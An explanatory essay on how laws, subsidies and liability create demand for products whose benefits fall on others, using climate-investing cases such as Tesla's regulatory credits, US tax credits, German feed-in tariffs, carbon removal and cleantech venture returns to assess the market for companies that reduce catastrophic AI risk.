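# Policy-created demand in climate investing and the missing market for AI safety

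## What does it mean for a policy to create a market?

Policy-created demand is buying that happens only because a law, subsidy, tax or public contract makes it worthwhile. Governments use it to spread technologies that benefit the public more than their buyers, and clean energy is the best-known case. Investors and donors face a similar problem with companies that reduce catastrophic AI risk, the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, damage on the scale of a national disaster, or loss of human control. These companies sell evaluation, auditing, monitoring, security, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) or insurance for AI systems. Their most likely customers are the frontier developers, who train the most capable general-purpose models, and the businesses that use those models. Whether they will pay depends a good deal on who would bear the harm the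 product prevents.

### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. Suppose a paper mill discharges waste into a river, killing fish and costing the fishing families downstream $120,000 a year. A filter that stops the discharge would cost the mill $60,000 a year and recover chemicals worth $10,000. The mill and the families together would be $70,000 a year better off with the filter, but the mill alone would be $50,000 worse off, so it keeps polluting. In the 1920s, the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of damage they cause, which would make the mill bear the $120,000 cost.

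An AI catastrophe that fell mostly on outsiders would have the same structure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), an early statement of this point, argued that a major AI disaster could harm a large part of society beyond the company and its customers, that the losses could exceed what the company or any insurer can cover, and that future generations have no way to penalise anyone. It therefore predicted that AI companies would under-invest in prevention. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, likened many AI harms to pollution and tobacco. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) added that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source.

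Most of this is theory. The 2025 edition conceded that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. It also noted an opposing incentive, since a reckless release can damage a developer's reputation and its users' trust.

Unlike the mill, which loses nothing when the fish die, an AI developer would probably suffer in a disaster it caused. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to build human-level AI, assumes that the loss falls equally on every competitor. Even so, a higher risk of catastrophe doesn't stop the race in the model. The intuition is that a developer who expects rivals to continue would face much the same disaster even if it held back.

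A developer acting in its own interest may turn down a safety measure that is worth far more to society than it costs. Suppose, for illustration, that an outside audit costs a developer $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in ten thousand, and that the developer would bear $100 billion of the loss. The audit prevents $100 million of expected loss a year, five times its cost, but the developer's share is only $10 million, half the cost, so it declines. The one-in-ten-thousand figure is the weak point of this example, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate an audit's value. Pollution damage is easier to measure, since an inspector can count dead fish. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the costs that AI firms leave to others, but accepts the parallel with environmental risk only in some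 narrow ways, such as the possibility of irreversible harm.

### When a customer buys

The mill and the developer are both applying the same rule. A customer buys when

*b* + *s* + *f* ≥ *p*

where *b* is the buyer's own benefit, *s* is the subsidy, *f* is the penalty, charge or expected liability that the buyer avoids by buying, and *p* is the price. Without any policy *s* and *f* are zero. The mill then compares $10,000 with $60,000, and the developer compares $10 million with $20 million. Each common type of policy changes one term on the left-hand side.

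| Policy | Term it changes | What it could look like for the mill | *b* + *s* + *f*, against a price of $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | *s* | The government pays $50,000 a year towards the filter | $60,000 |
| Mandate | *f* | Mills without a filter risk a $400,000 fine, with a one-in-five chance of inspection each year | $90,000 |
| Carbon price or other pollution charge | *f* | The mill pays $120,000 a year for its discharge | $130,000 |
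| Liability rule | *f* | The families can sue for $120,000 a year, with an even chance of winning | $70,000 |
| Public contract | *b* | The state buys paper only from mills with filters, and the contract is worth $55,000 a year in profit | $65,000 |

The mill now buys in every row, but some of the margins are thin. If the inspectorate loses half its staff and the chance of a visit drops to one in ten, the mandate is worth only $40,000 to the mill. The sum falls to $50,000, and the mill goes back to polluting and risks an inspection. So the demand a law creates depends heavily on how the state enforces it. Liability works only on a defendant who can pay. If the $100 billion in the earlier example is everything the developer owns, a right to sue adds nothing to *f*, because the disaster has already wiped out anything a court could award.

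A public contract can also work more directly than the table suggests. When a government buys the filter, it counts the reduced harm to its citizens as a benefit, so the harm is no longer external to the buyer's decision.

The condition also distinguishes demand that policy creates from demand that policy only subsidizes. Policy creates demand only where *b* alone is below *p* and the policy closes the gap. If a filter cost only $8,000 a year, the mill would buy one without help. A subsidy would still put public money into the filter trade, but it would not create a new customer. A company's income from policy is therefore a rough upper limit on how much of its demand policy created, and the true amount can be much lower.

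### Demand-pull and technology-push

Every policy in the table is a demand-pull policy, which creates paying customers for a product or increases their number. A technology-push policy pays for research or company formation and creates no customers. *Breaking the ICE* (Luetkehaus et al., 2024) gives consumer purchase grants as an example of demand-pull and cheaper research and development as an example of technology-push. An advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone makes it, creates demand before the product exists. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cites as an example Frontier, a $1.8 billion commitment to buy carbon removal led by the payments company Stripe.

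In the purchase condition, a research grant can lower *p* over time by making the product cheaper to build, but it doesn't change *s* or *f*. Push alone therefore creates a market only if the price falls to the level of the buyer's own benefit. This happens fairly readily for a product like a solar panel, which also produces electricity. If the buyer's own benefit is close to zero, research grants can improve the product for decades without anyone buying it.

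Civilian nuclear power got both kinds of help. In *To Boost Energy Innovation, Pull Technologies Into the Market* (Issues in Science and Technology), David Hart recounts that the US Navy was the first adopter of the light-water reactor, and that federal guarantees on construction costs and limits on liability then persuaded utilities to follow. He thinks the reactors would have come online much more slowly without these measures, if at all. The liability limit seems to contradict the table. Reactor buyers want less liability because a reactor can cause the harm that people sue over, whereas a safety product prevents such harm, so its buyers have more reason to pay when liability is heavy. A cap on damages for AI developers might well speed up the sale of AI, but it would weaken the case for buying safety work.

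Demand-pull also has limits. In theory, a larger expected market attracts more inventors by raising the payoff to a successful invention. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and government-led incentives for non-incremental technical change* (Nemet, 2009) tested this on wind power and found that filings of the most highly cited patents fell steeply just as policy was creating a multi-billion-dollar market. Wind is a single technology, and a drop in important patents does not mean that turbines stopped getting better or cheaper. Still, the result casts doubt on the expectation that a guaranteed market will produce new science. If AI safety followed the same pattern, a law requiring audits would lead to many audits using methods firms already know, but not necessarily to new methods.

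### What venture investors need

Venture capital firms raise money from pension funds, foundations and wealthy families, invest it in young companies in exchange for shares, and usually have about ten years to return it. They invest in stages. A small seed round lets the founders build something, a Series A (the first large round) follows if the early signs are good, and later rounds depend on growth. Investors get their money back at the exit, when another company buys the startup or it lists on the stock market. Most startups disappoint, so the few that do very well must make up for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Twelve fail, seven return what they received, and one returns fifty times its investment. The fund turns $100 million into $285 million, and $250 million of that comes from one company. Investors call this pattern the power law. In a discussion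 of climate startups published by Stanford eCorner (2024), one speaker said the companies worth looking for are good businesses that can scale and deliver the returns a venture capitalist needs under the power law, whether or not anyone would think of them as climate companies.

This kind of investor needs a market big enough to support one very large winner, and needs it within the life of the fund. A few loyal customers are not enough, and a law that takes effect in year twelve comes too late. Some people who build safety tools find even the usual investment horizon too short. At an online meeting of investors and founders described in Mozilla Ventures' *(Human) agents of impact are shaping the algorithm for ‘good AI’*, Susan Bratton objected that a safe and auditable platform takes time to build and that a horizon of five to seven years may not suit it.

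### The comparison with climate investing

Investors who compare AI with climate mostly do so to bring other investors in. In ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*, Dan Firger, who runs a climate-finance advisory firm, draws lessons from a decade of climate finance. He wants shareholders to question companies about AI now, form coalitions, and work through financial regulators, whose backing gave climate disclosure its standing. He does not claim that climate companies have customers because of policy. He does note that AI risk has no agreed measure comparable to greenhouse gas emissions. This matters for anyone who hopes to copy climate policy, because a carbon price is charged per tonne of emissions and catastrophic AI risk has no equivalent unit yet.

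Chris Jurgens of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founders, comes closer to the question of demand. At the online meeting that Mozilla Ventures describes, convened by the news outlet ImpactAlpha, he said that investors should treat AI assurance and safety technology as a field of its own, as they do health or climate. In ImpactAlpha's *Shaping the algorithm* he said the industry should supply "the seat belts and catalytic converters and stoplights" for AI. These three products have different customers. A seat belt protects the person who buys the car. A catalytic converter mostly benefits people nearby rather than the driver, and carmakers fit it because they could hardly meet emission rules without it. Cities buy the stoplights. Protection against catastrophe looks most like the catalytic converter, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer.

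ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* describes Omidyar's plans for an investor network and affiliated fund under Mike Kubzansky, the firm's outgoing head. They would back algorithm auditing and deepfake detection and also call for regulation. Investors in safety companies would thus be campaigning for rules that could bring those companies customers.

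Other writers use the comparison to draw lessons for policy. The 2023 Second Thoughts essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* credits progress on climate to a patchwork of efficiency standards, subsidies, research grants and rebates. It adds that incentives must be backed by mandates, because polluters often ignore measures that would save them money, and that the same may be true of AI. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that climate change and AI safety are both primarily policy problems, held back more by a lack of political will than a lack of technical solutions.

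The comparison rests on two independent claims, that climate ventures profit largely because of policy and that regulation creates little demand for reducing catastrophic AI risk. The first is wrong if most of these companies' customers would have bought without the policy. The second is wrong if existing laws already push *f* high enough, or if developers have enough reason of their own to pay. Even if both claims are right, new AI laws might not do for safety companies what climate policy did for clean energy, because a law can require people to buy something that barely reduces the risk.

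The most likely objection is that companies will pay for safety without new rules. *Why AI safety should be for profit* argues that lawsuits, fines and nervous investors already make companies act. Its example is Character.AI, a chatbot company that announced new safety features only after families sued it over the deaths of young users. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Ralston cites cybersecurity, which he values at $300 billion, as proof that protection can be a large business. He has a financial stake in this argument because he runs a fund that invests in safety startups.

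Both examples are sound, but they involve harm that comes back to the company. A firm that buys cybersecurity is largely protecting its own data and customers, and identifiable plaintiffs sued Character.AI while it was still in business. Ralston accepts that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work against the gravest dangers, including existential threats from misaligned systems. Mawby and Landes, in *AI safety needs startups*, also favour for-profit companies, but they write that markets are "terrible at pricing safety" and that without regulation companies pass their risks on to society. They still argue for founding companies because the alternatives, such as non-profits and academic research, lack the money, customer feedback and distribution channels to turn safety research into safer outcomes. They add that governments can mandate safety once companies can buy it.

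In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the market a larger role, through business customers, investors and insurers who want proof that a model is safe. But they doubt this demand will be enough, because some frontier developers do not prioritise selling to businesses, or even releasing their models externally, and some may see a short-term advantage in cutting corners. They therefore describe mandatory audits as a hedge in case market forces prove too weak, though they warn that a mandate could burden developers without a matching gain in safety. Several of the authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business from a mandate.

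## How much of climate companies' income comes from public policy?

Public policy adds to climate companies' income in several ways, but their accounts show only some of them. When a carmaker sells a regulatory credit to a rival, it records the money as revenue. A tax credit for making batteries usually appears as a lower production cost. If the government gives the customer a rebate, the company records an ordinary sale. Policy income can be a tiny share of revenue but a very large share of profit, as it is at Tesla.

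### Tesla's regulatory credits

A regulatory credit is a tradable certificate that a company earns by exceeding a legal standard and sells to companies that fall short of it. US fuel-economy law, for instance, sets an average that each carmaker's fleet must reach. Tesla sells only electric vehicles, so it easily beats the average and has credits to sell. If a rival that sells mostly pickup trucks faces a $300 million fine for missing the standard, it will pay up to $300 million for credits that cover the shortfall. A credit has no other use, so *b* in the purchase condition is zero, and policy creates all of the demand through *f*, the fine that the rival avoids.

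In its annual report, Tesla (2025) describes the extra cost of supplying credits as negligible, so nearly every dollar is profit before tax.

| Year | Credit revenue | Share of total revenue | Compared with pre-tax profit | Compared with net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1,790 million | 1.8% | 18% of $9,973 million | 12% of $14,997 million |
| 2024 | $2,763 million | 2.8% | 31% of $8,990 million | 39% of $7,091 million |
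| 2025 | $1,993 million | 2.1% | 38% of $5,278 million | 53% of $3,794 million |

Tesla's credit revenue roughly doubled as a share of pre-tax profit between 2023 and 2025, mainly because the rest of the business earned less. Credit revenue rose only 11% over that period. Commentators often compare the credits with net income, which can mislead because credit revenue is measured before tax and net income after it. Tesla's 2023 net income also included a $5.0 billion tax benefit unrelated to that year's car sales.

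Tesla depended most on the credits when it was younger. In 2020, its first full year of profit, it sold $1.58 billion of credits and earned $721 million, so it would have made a loss without them. In 2025, it would have earned about $3.3 billion before tax even without selling credits.

In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that cut the fine for missing the fuel-economy standard to zero. The standard stayed in force, but a carmaker that faces no fine has little reason to buy a credit. Tesla's future credit sales under contracts of more than a year fell by $3.84 billion (82%) during 2025, to $841 million. Tesla names the law as one of the causes.

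Tesla's credit revenue took longer to fall. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) reports credit sales of $439 million in the second quarter of 2025, then $417 million, $542 million, $380 million and $146 million in the next four quarters. Sales in the first half of 2026 were about half those in the first half of 2025. Some income remains because Tesla also sells credits in other countries and under other rules.

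Tesla's operating income in the second quarter of 2026 fell by 57% from a year earlier to $398 million, and credit sales still equalled 37% of it. Net income fell by only 5%, to $1,114 million, but $590 million of that quarter's pre-tax profit came from outside Tesla's operations. In the third quarter, operating income was $718 million, 56% lower than a year before. ABC Color's *Tesla reduce un 19,5 % su beneficio hasta septiembre* (2026) reports that Tesla attributed this mainly to spending on AI and other research, share-based pay and administration, and partly to lower credit revenue.

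Car sales held up better. US buyers could claim a $7,500 tax credit on an electric car until the end of September 2025. Michigan Public (2026), a US radio network, describes a rush to buy before the deadline and a drop in sales after it. Tesla's worldwide deliveries followed the same pattern, falling from 497,099 in the third quarter of 2025 to 358,023 in the first quarter of 2026. By the third quarter of 2026 they had recovered to 486,532, 2% below a year earlier. Growth in countries such as South Korea and Australia may hide a weaker American market in these totals, and some foreign buyers get subsidies too. Even so, the end of US support seems to have reduced Tesla's profit a good deal without losing it many customers.

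### Tax credits for makers and buyers

Since 2023 the United States has also given manufacturers a fixed tax credit, under Section 45X of the tax code, for each battery, solar panel or key component they make in the country and sell. The credit goes to the seller, but it works as a demand-pull policy because the company earns it only on goods it sells. The manufacturer can use the money to lower its prices or keep it as profit.

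Tesla earned $565 million of these manufacturing credits on its cars in 2025 and another $1.12 billion in its energy business, which sells large batteries to utilities. The energy business's gross profit (revenue minus production costs) was 29.8% of its sales. Without the credit it would have been about 21%, which is still healthy. Adding the regulatory credits brings Tesla's visible policy income to $3.7 billion, equal to 70% of its pre-tax profit. Removing the policies wouldn't necessarily cut profit by 70%, because without the manufacturing credit Tesla might have charged more for its batteries or made more of them abroad.

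First Solar, the largest American maker of solar panels, depends on the credit more heavily. Figures from its filings, collected by the data site EdgarTools, show gross profit rising from $70 million in 2022 to $1,301 million in 2023, the first year of the credit, and to $2,120 million in 2025. The credit can't explain the whole increase, because 2022 was an unusually bad year and sales grew by 27% in 2023. In 2021, First Solar had a gross profit of $730 million without the credit. But its *Annual Report 2025* names the credit among the reasons for its strong margin.

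The law sets the credit at 7 cents per watt for a finished panel and 4 cents for the solar cell inside it, plus a further payment for the wafer on which the cell sits. First Solar sold 17.5 gigawatts of panels in 2025 for about $5.2 billion, or 30 cents a watt. For a panel made entirely in the United States, the government therefore adds at least 11 cents to the customer's 30. If only half of the panels earned those 11 cents, the credit would still be worth about $960 million, or 60% of the $1.6 billion in operating income that GreentechLead's *First Solar 2025 Results* (2026) gives for the year. Margins have since grown, and First Solar (2026) reported a gross profit equal to 52% of sales for the first half of 2026.

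Most young companies owe no tax, so a tax credit is of little direct use to them. The law therefore lets manufacturers sell their credits to other taxpayers for cash. T1 Energy, a Texas solar manufacturer, made its first sale in December 2025, when a US financial institution bought $160 million of its credits (Bloomberg Government, *T1 Energy Completes First Sale of Section 45X Tax Credits*, 2025). Larger companies sell credits too. First Solar (2026) cites these sales as the main reason its cash, net of debt, rose from $1.5 billion to $2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

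Another pair of credits goes to the owners of power plants. An investment tax credit covers a share of what a project costs, typically 30%, so the owner of a $100 million solar farm gets $30 million back. A production tax credit pays for each kilowatt-hour the plant generates. The companies that supply the panels or turbines don't report either credit as policy income, although both can determine whether they have a customer. The 2025 law is phasing out both credits for wind and solar. A farm that began construction after 4 July 2026 gets neither unless it starts operating by the end of 2027. Large batteries keep the investment credit into the 2030s, subject to limits on foreign components, so part of Tesla's energy revenue still depends on a subsidy that its accounts don't list separately.

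### Germany's guaranteed price for solar power

Germany instead used a feed-in tariff. Its Renewable Energy Sources Act of 2000 required grid operators to buy solar power from anyone who produced it, at a fixed price for twenty years. From 2004, the owner of a small rooftop system received about 57 cents per kilowatt-hour, while wholesale electricity cost around 3 cents.

Suppose a household in 2004 paid €27,500 for panels that produced 4,750 kilowatt-hours a year. At the guaranteed price, it earned about €2,700 a year, recovered its money in roughly ten years and could expect another ten years of income. At the wholesale price, it would have earned about €140 a year, and the panels would have worn out long before they paid for themselves. The tariff created nearly all of this demand. Other electricity customers funded the tariff through a surcharge on their bills until 2022, when the federal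 government began funding it from its budget.

The law cut the tariff for each new group of installations as panels became cheaper. By 2025 a new small rooftop system earned less than 8 cents for each kilowatt-hour it sent to the grid. German households still install panels, largely because each kilowatt-hour they use themselves saves them the retail price of close to 40 cents. In the purchase condition, *b* has replaced much of *s*. Policy still affects the calculation, because taxes and grid charges make up a large part of that retail price.

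Germany's tariff helped make solar power cheap by giving Chinese manufacturers a large and predictable market early on. Japan, Spain, Italy, the United States and China also subsidised solar power, and the Chinese manufacturers built factories on a scale that nobody in Europe matched. Researchers often describe the drop in price with a learning curve, in which the price falls by a constant percentage each time total production doubles. World solar capacity grew from about 1 gigawatt in 2000 to more than 2,000 gigawatts in 2024, or about eleven doublings. If each doubling cuts the price by a fifth, the final price is 0.8¹¹, or about 9%, of the starting price. Panel prices fell even further. The curve doesn't prove that policy caused the fall, because cheaper panels also attract more buyers and government research had been improving the technology since the 1970s.

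The cost of solar power fell enormously while its market was subsidised, and much of the fall came from larger factories, thinner wafers and better production methods. This makes the drop in important wind-power patents that Nemet found look less discouraging, since a guaranteed market may be better at making a known product cheaper than at producing a new one.

It also didn't guarantee a profit for the companies that Germans expected to benefit. Q-Cells, a German company once the world's largest maker of solar cells, lost customers to cheaper Asian panels and filed for insolvency in 2012, when demand in Germany was still near its peak.

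### Quotas for clean power and fuel

A quota requires energy sellers to get part of their supply from approved sources. About half of US states have one for electricity. A wind farm receives a certificate for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a utility that is short of certificates must buy them or pay a penalty. As with Tesla's credits, the penalty caps a certificate's value.

Some quotas end up requiring no more than the market is already doing. In 2005 Texas set a target of 10,000 megawatts of renewable capacity by 2025. Developers reached it about fifteen years early and kept building, because the state has strong winds and plenty of land and the federal production credit also paid them. Once they passed the target, the quota created almost no further demand.

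Fuel quotas work similarly. The federal government required US refiners and importers to supply 22.33 billion gallons of renewable fuel in 2025, or to buy credits from companies that had supplied more than their share. Up to 15 billion gallons could be ordinary corn ethanol. Refiners would buy much of that ethanol anyway, because it raises the octane rating of petrol cheaply. Renewable diesel, made from vegetable oil or used cooking fat, usually costs more than ordinary diesel and does the same job. Renewable diesel producers therefore depend on the quota for most of their customers, while ethanol producers may depend on it for relatively few.

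### The EU carbon price as income

The European Union limits the total emissions of its power plants, heavy industry, ships and airlines. Each company must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits, and companies can trade these allowances. An allowance cost roughly €60 to €90 during 2025.

A carbon price increases a wind farm's income by raising its competitors' costs. A modern gas plant emits about 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so at €75 an allowance it must charge about €28 more per megawatt-hour. In European power markets, the most expensive plant needed to meet demand sets the price for all plants. When that plant burns gas, the wind farm also receives the extra €28, although it has no emissions to pay for. If electricity sells at €90 per megawatt-hour, the carbon price accounts for about 31% of the wind farm's income in that hour.

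The share over a whole year is lower, because gas plants often don't set the price on windy or sunny days and many wind farms sell their power under long fixed-price contracts. The wind farms' accounts don't list carbon income, so an investor would have to estimate it by modelling what electricity would have cost without the carbon price.

Some of the early benefit went to the wrong companies. Governments gave steel and cement makers free allowances based on past production. When the 2008 recession cut output, many had allowances left over and could sell them without having made their factories any cleaner.

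### One tonne of carbon dioxide from the air

Direct air capture plants use fans and chemicals to remove carbon dioxide from ordinary air, and operators store it deep underground. This benefits the climate, but the buyer gets no electricity, fuel or transport in return. Carbon removal is the climate product here most like the safety audit in the previous section, because the benefits of both go mostly to people other than the buyer.

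The main US support is a tax credit under Section 45Q of the tax code. The Carbon Capture Coalition's *OBBB fact sheet* (2025) reports that the credit for carbon dioxide captured from the air and stored rose from $50 a tonne under a 2018 law to $180 under the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. The 2025 budget law cut much other climate support but kept this rate, which still applies in December 2026. Inflation adjustments begin in 2027, according to the Payne Institute's *Keeping Up with Carbon*.

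To qualify for the credit, a plant must capture at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year (IEA, *Inflation Reduction Act 2022*). According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *45Q fact sheet* (2025), construction must begin before 2033, and only projects that meet rules on wages and apprenticeships get the full rate. Others get a fifth of it, or $36. The owner must also prove that the carbon dioxide is securely underground. In December 2025 the IRS (2025) published a fallback method of proof in case the Environmental Protection Agency did not open its usual reporting system for that year.

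Now suppose that a plant spends $600 to capture and store one tonne, and that a technology company with a climate pledge is willing to pay $450 for it. Both numbers are assumptions. Real costs and prices vary widely, from a few hundred dollars a tonne to more than $1,000. The plant's margin is

*m* = *v* + *q* − *c*

where *v* is the voluntary buyer's payment, *q* is the tax credit and *c* is the cost.

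| Situation | *v* | *q* | *c* | Margin per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax credit | $450 | $0 | $600 | −$150 |
| Credit at the 2018 rate | $450 | $50 | $600 | −$100 |
| Credit at the present rate | $450 | $180 | $600 | +$30 |
| Present rate, but the plant sells the credit to a bank for 93% of its value | $450 | $167 | $600 | +$17 |
| Plant fails the wage and apprenticeship rules | $450 | $36 | $600 | −$114 |
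| Present rate, but no voluntary buyer | $0 | $180 | $600 | −$420 |

The tax credit creates this sale by turning the plant's loss into a small profit, but it supplies only $180 of the $630 that the plant receives. The other 71% comes from a company that buys voluntarily, and the plant would lose money if that company lowered its offer by more than $30. To survive on the tax credit alone, the plant would have to cut its costs by 70%. Few companies buy removals voluntarily, and some of them have promised to buy years in advance to help the industry start.

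For a plant that captures 100,000 tonnes a year, the credit at its present rate turns a yearly loss of $15 million into a yearly profit of $3 million. An investor in that plant is betting that the credit will last and that voluntary buyers will keep paying well above the credit rate.

The law also determines what kind of capture gets customers. Oil companies will pay something for carbon dioxide because they can inject it into ageing wells to force out more oil. Before 2025, this use earned a lower credit than permanent storage alone. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the new law raised it to the same maximum of $180. A capture company can now sell to an oil company without losing any credit, although the extra oil will offset part of the climate benefit.

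### Which companies depend on policy?

Almost no buyers of carbon removal benefit directly from it, so a company that sells it needs either public policy or customers who strongly want to help. At present, it usually needs both.

Solar panels and batteries also depended on policy at first for large-scale energy use, but in some places they no longer do. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mostly because households and factories wanted to escape expensive and unreliable grid power. Lithium-ion batteries had private customers from the start, who bought them in camcorders, phones and laptops, and subsidies for electric cars later paid for much larger factories. The price of a battery pack has fallen by about 90% since 2010. Policy still speeds up sales of both products, but many buyers would now choose them without it.

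A company can depend on policy even when demand for its product does not. Americans will still buy solar panels if Section 45X disappears, but they may not buy them from First Solar, whose US factories compete with cheaper Asian producers and also rely on tariffs. Tesla is in a stronger position because it has kept most of its customers and its business has so far been profitable without the credits, though only narrowly in some recent quarters.

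Energy-saving software seems to need the least help from public policy. If a program costs an office owner $40,000 a year and cuts a $1 million electricity bill by 10%, the owner gains $60,000 without a subsidy. But the customer is often a utility, which would normally prefer to sell more electricity. Opower, an American software company that Oracle bought for $532 million in 2016, sent households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The reports cut consumption by around 2%, which saved the households money, but utilities paid for them, largely because many states required utilities to reduce their customers' energy use.

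Carbon removal and renewable diesel companies therefore profit largely because of policy, and much of First Solar's recent profit also comes from it. Tesla profited largely because of policy in 2020, but that is only partly true now. Solar power as a whole depended on policy more in the past than it does today, because policy supported it while it was too expensive to sell without help. Policy contributes least to the profits of companies whose software building owners buy to lower their own bills.

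These examples over-represent companies that survived long enough to publish accounts. Most venture-backed climate companies are private and much younger, and many sell products that are still more expensive than the alternative. Their position may be closer to Tesla's in 2020 than to Tesla's today.

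## Do climate investors do better when policy is stronger?

An investor's return depends on both the price they paid for a company's shares and what the company later earns. Investors can lose money on a startup even when a subsidy brings it plenty of customers, if they overpaid or a competitor served those customers for less. Policy was generous for most of the first boom in clean energy startups, yet investors lost a great deal of money.

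### The first cleantech boom and bust

American venture capitalists, who called the sector cleantech, backed 16 new companies in 2006 and nearly 120 in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust, a Chicago organisation that funds clean energy startups. Policy helped attract them. Congress had passed tax credits for wind and solar power in 2005, Germany was paying its guaranteed price, and from 2009 President Obama's stimulus programme added more than $100 billion in grants, loans and tax incentives. Rising fuel prices helped too, since petrol in the United States cost about four times as much in 2008 as in 1998.

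*Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2017) estimates that venture firms spent over $25 billion on cleantech startups from 2006 to 2011 and got back less than half. For an earlier working paper, Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan (2016) used public data to follow companies that raised a Series A in those years, and counted what the Series A investors had received by the end of 2014. More than 90% of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed to return the money invested in them.

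| Type of company | Returned per dollar of Series A money | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New materials, chemicals or processes | About $0.17 | Solyndra (solar panels) |
| New combinations of existing hardware | $0.05 | Better Place (electric cars and charging) |
| Software | About $3.50 | Opower (household energy reports) |
| Finance and construction using proven technology | $0.25 | Solar farm developers |
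| Other services | $0.20 | Waste processing, efficiency consulting |

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons why companies built on new science did so badly. Their technology took longer to develop than the three to five years venture investors prefer to wait. They needed hundreds of millions of dollars for factories, sometimes before the technology worked. They sold into commodity markets, where a new solar panel had to compete on price with a cheap silicon one, and margins were too thin to pay for more research. And the utilities and industrial companies that might have acquired these companies disliked risk and would not pay extra for growth.

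New medicines are also slow and expensive to develop, but large drug companies buy startups whose products have passed some trials and are not yet approved. About 6% of the medical startups ended in a favourable acquisition, compared with less than 4% of the cleantech startups.

These figures rely heavily on estimates. When buyers kept the price of an acquisition private, as they often did, the researchers assumed that investors broke even, which probably overstated returns. They also assumed that Series A investors owned 12% of each company at exit. The yearly samples are so small that one company can greatly change the result. Including Google's $3.2 billion purchase of Nest, which makes smart thermostats, raises the average annual return on companies funded in 2010 from −23% to 45%. But the overall loss is so large that better data would probably not turn it into a profit.

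Solar startups failed even as demand for solar power grew fast. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 despite over $500 million in federal loan guarantees. The world installed more than four times as much solar capacity that year as in 2008, but most buyers chose ordinary silicon panels, many of them from China. Policy had created plenty of demand for solar panels, but not for Solyndra's, and it later failed to save Q-Cells in Germany.

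Some investors made money from companies that later failed. KiOR, which turned plant waste into fuel, listed on the stock market in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Gaddy and colleagues warn that their results may make biofuels look better than they were, because they count a listing as a success even if the company later disappoints the people who bought its shares.

### Was the problem money or customers?

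Clean energy startups may have failed because they needed more money and time than venture funds could give, or because too few people would pay for clean energy. Governments could help with the first problem by funding startups directly, but the second would hinder public investment too. Van den Heuvel and Popp (2022), in *The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy*, try to separate the two explanations with data on 149,358 US companies launched between 2000 and 2020 in clean energy, electric vehicles, information technology and biotech.

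Some clean energy companies make largely digital products, such as smart sensors or software for managing batteries. Those that eventually exited had raised an average of $50 million after their Series A, about the same as information technology companies and roughly half as much as other clean energy companies. The digital companies did better than other clean energy companies at first, but those that raised a Series A after 2014 exited about as rarely as the rest, which suggests that the need for capital was not the main obstacle.

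The second test is whether investors missed good companies. If venture money for clean energy were unusually scarce, only the most promising companies would get it, and they should do much better than the rest. Among startups founded between 2010 and 2016, those that raised a Series A were 36 percentage points more likely to exit than those that didn't, in both information technology and biotech. The difference was 12 points in digital clean energy and 3 points in other clean energy, and neither was statistically significant.

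van den Heuvel and Popp conclude that weak demand was the main problem, because buyers did not have to pay for the pollution that clean energy avoids. Their tests do count against a simple shortage of money. They count less against the rest of Gaddy and colleagues' explanation, since a company with no likely acquirer will struggle to exit however much it raises. The two accounts also overlap. Thin commodity margins are partly a demand problem, because a factory gets the same use from clean electricity as from coal power and won't pay more for it unless a policy adds to *s* or *f*.

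The study also gives some evidence on technology-push policy. Clean energy startups that received public money within two years of launch were about 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A, while those that received private seed money were about 11 points more likely. Among startups that raised a Series A, early public money made no measurable difference to the chance of exit. The grants seem to have helped companies reach investors but not find customers, although the agencies may also have picked companies that investors would have funded anyway.

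### A Senate election as a test of expected demand

In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the Waxman–Markey bill, which would have set a national limit on carbon emissions and let companies trade allowances. The Democrats had just enough senators to overcome a filibuster. Then Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts died in August, and on 19 January 2010 a Republican, Scott Brown, unexpectedly won his seat. After that, the bill had little chance of becoming law. The election suddenly reduced the demand that venture investors could expect future policy to create.

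van den Heuvel and Popp compare startups that raised their first Series A shortly before the election with those that raised it shortly after. They leave out the first two weeks of January, when polls were already pointing to a Brown victory. Clean energy's share of these first rounds fell from 4.9% in the nine months before to 3.7% in the nine months after, a drop of about a quarter.

To compare how the companies fared, they use information technology startups as a control group, since the climate bill hardly affected them but the wider economy did. The estimated effect is

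effect = (*C*<sub>before</sub> − *C*<sub>after</sub>) − (*T*<sub>before</sub> − *T*<sub>after</sub>)

where *C* is the success rate of clean energy companies and *T* that of information technology companies, after allowing for the state each company is in. In the six-month window, clean energy companies funded before the vote were 37.9 percentage points less likely to raise a later round (a Series B or C) than those funded after it. Information technology companies funded before the vote were 3.6 points more likely to do so. The estimated effect is therefore −41.5 points.

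| Outcome for clean energy companies funded before the vote | Six months either side | Nine months either side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised a later round | −41.5 points (significant) | −25.2 points (not significant) |
| Exited | −5.3 points (not significant) | +16.3 points (not significant) |
| Returned at least five times the Series A investment | −9.0 points (weakly significant) | −11.0 points (significant) |

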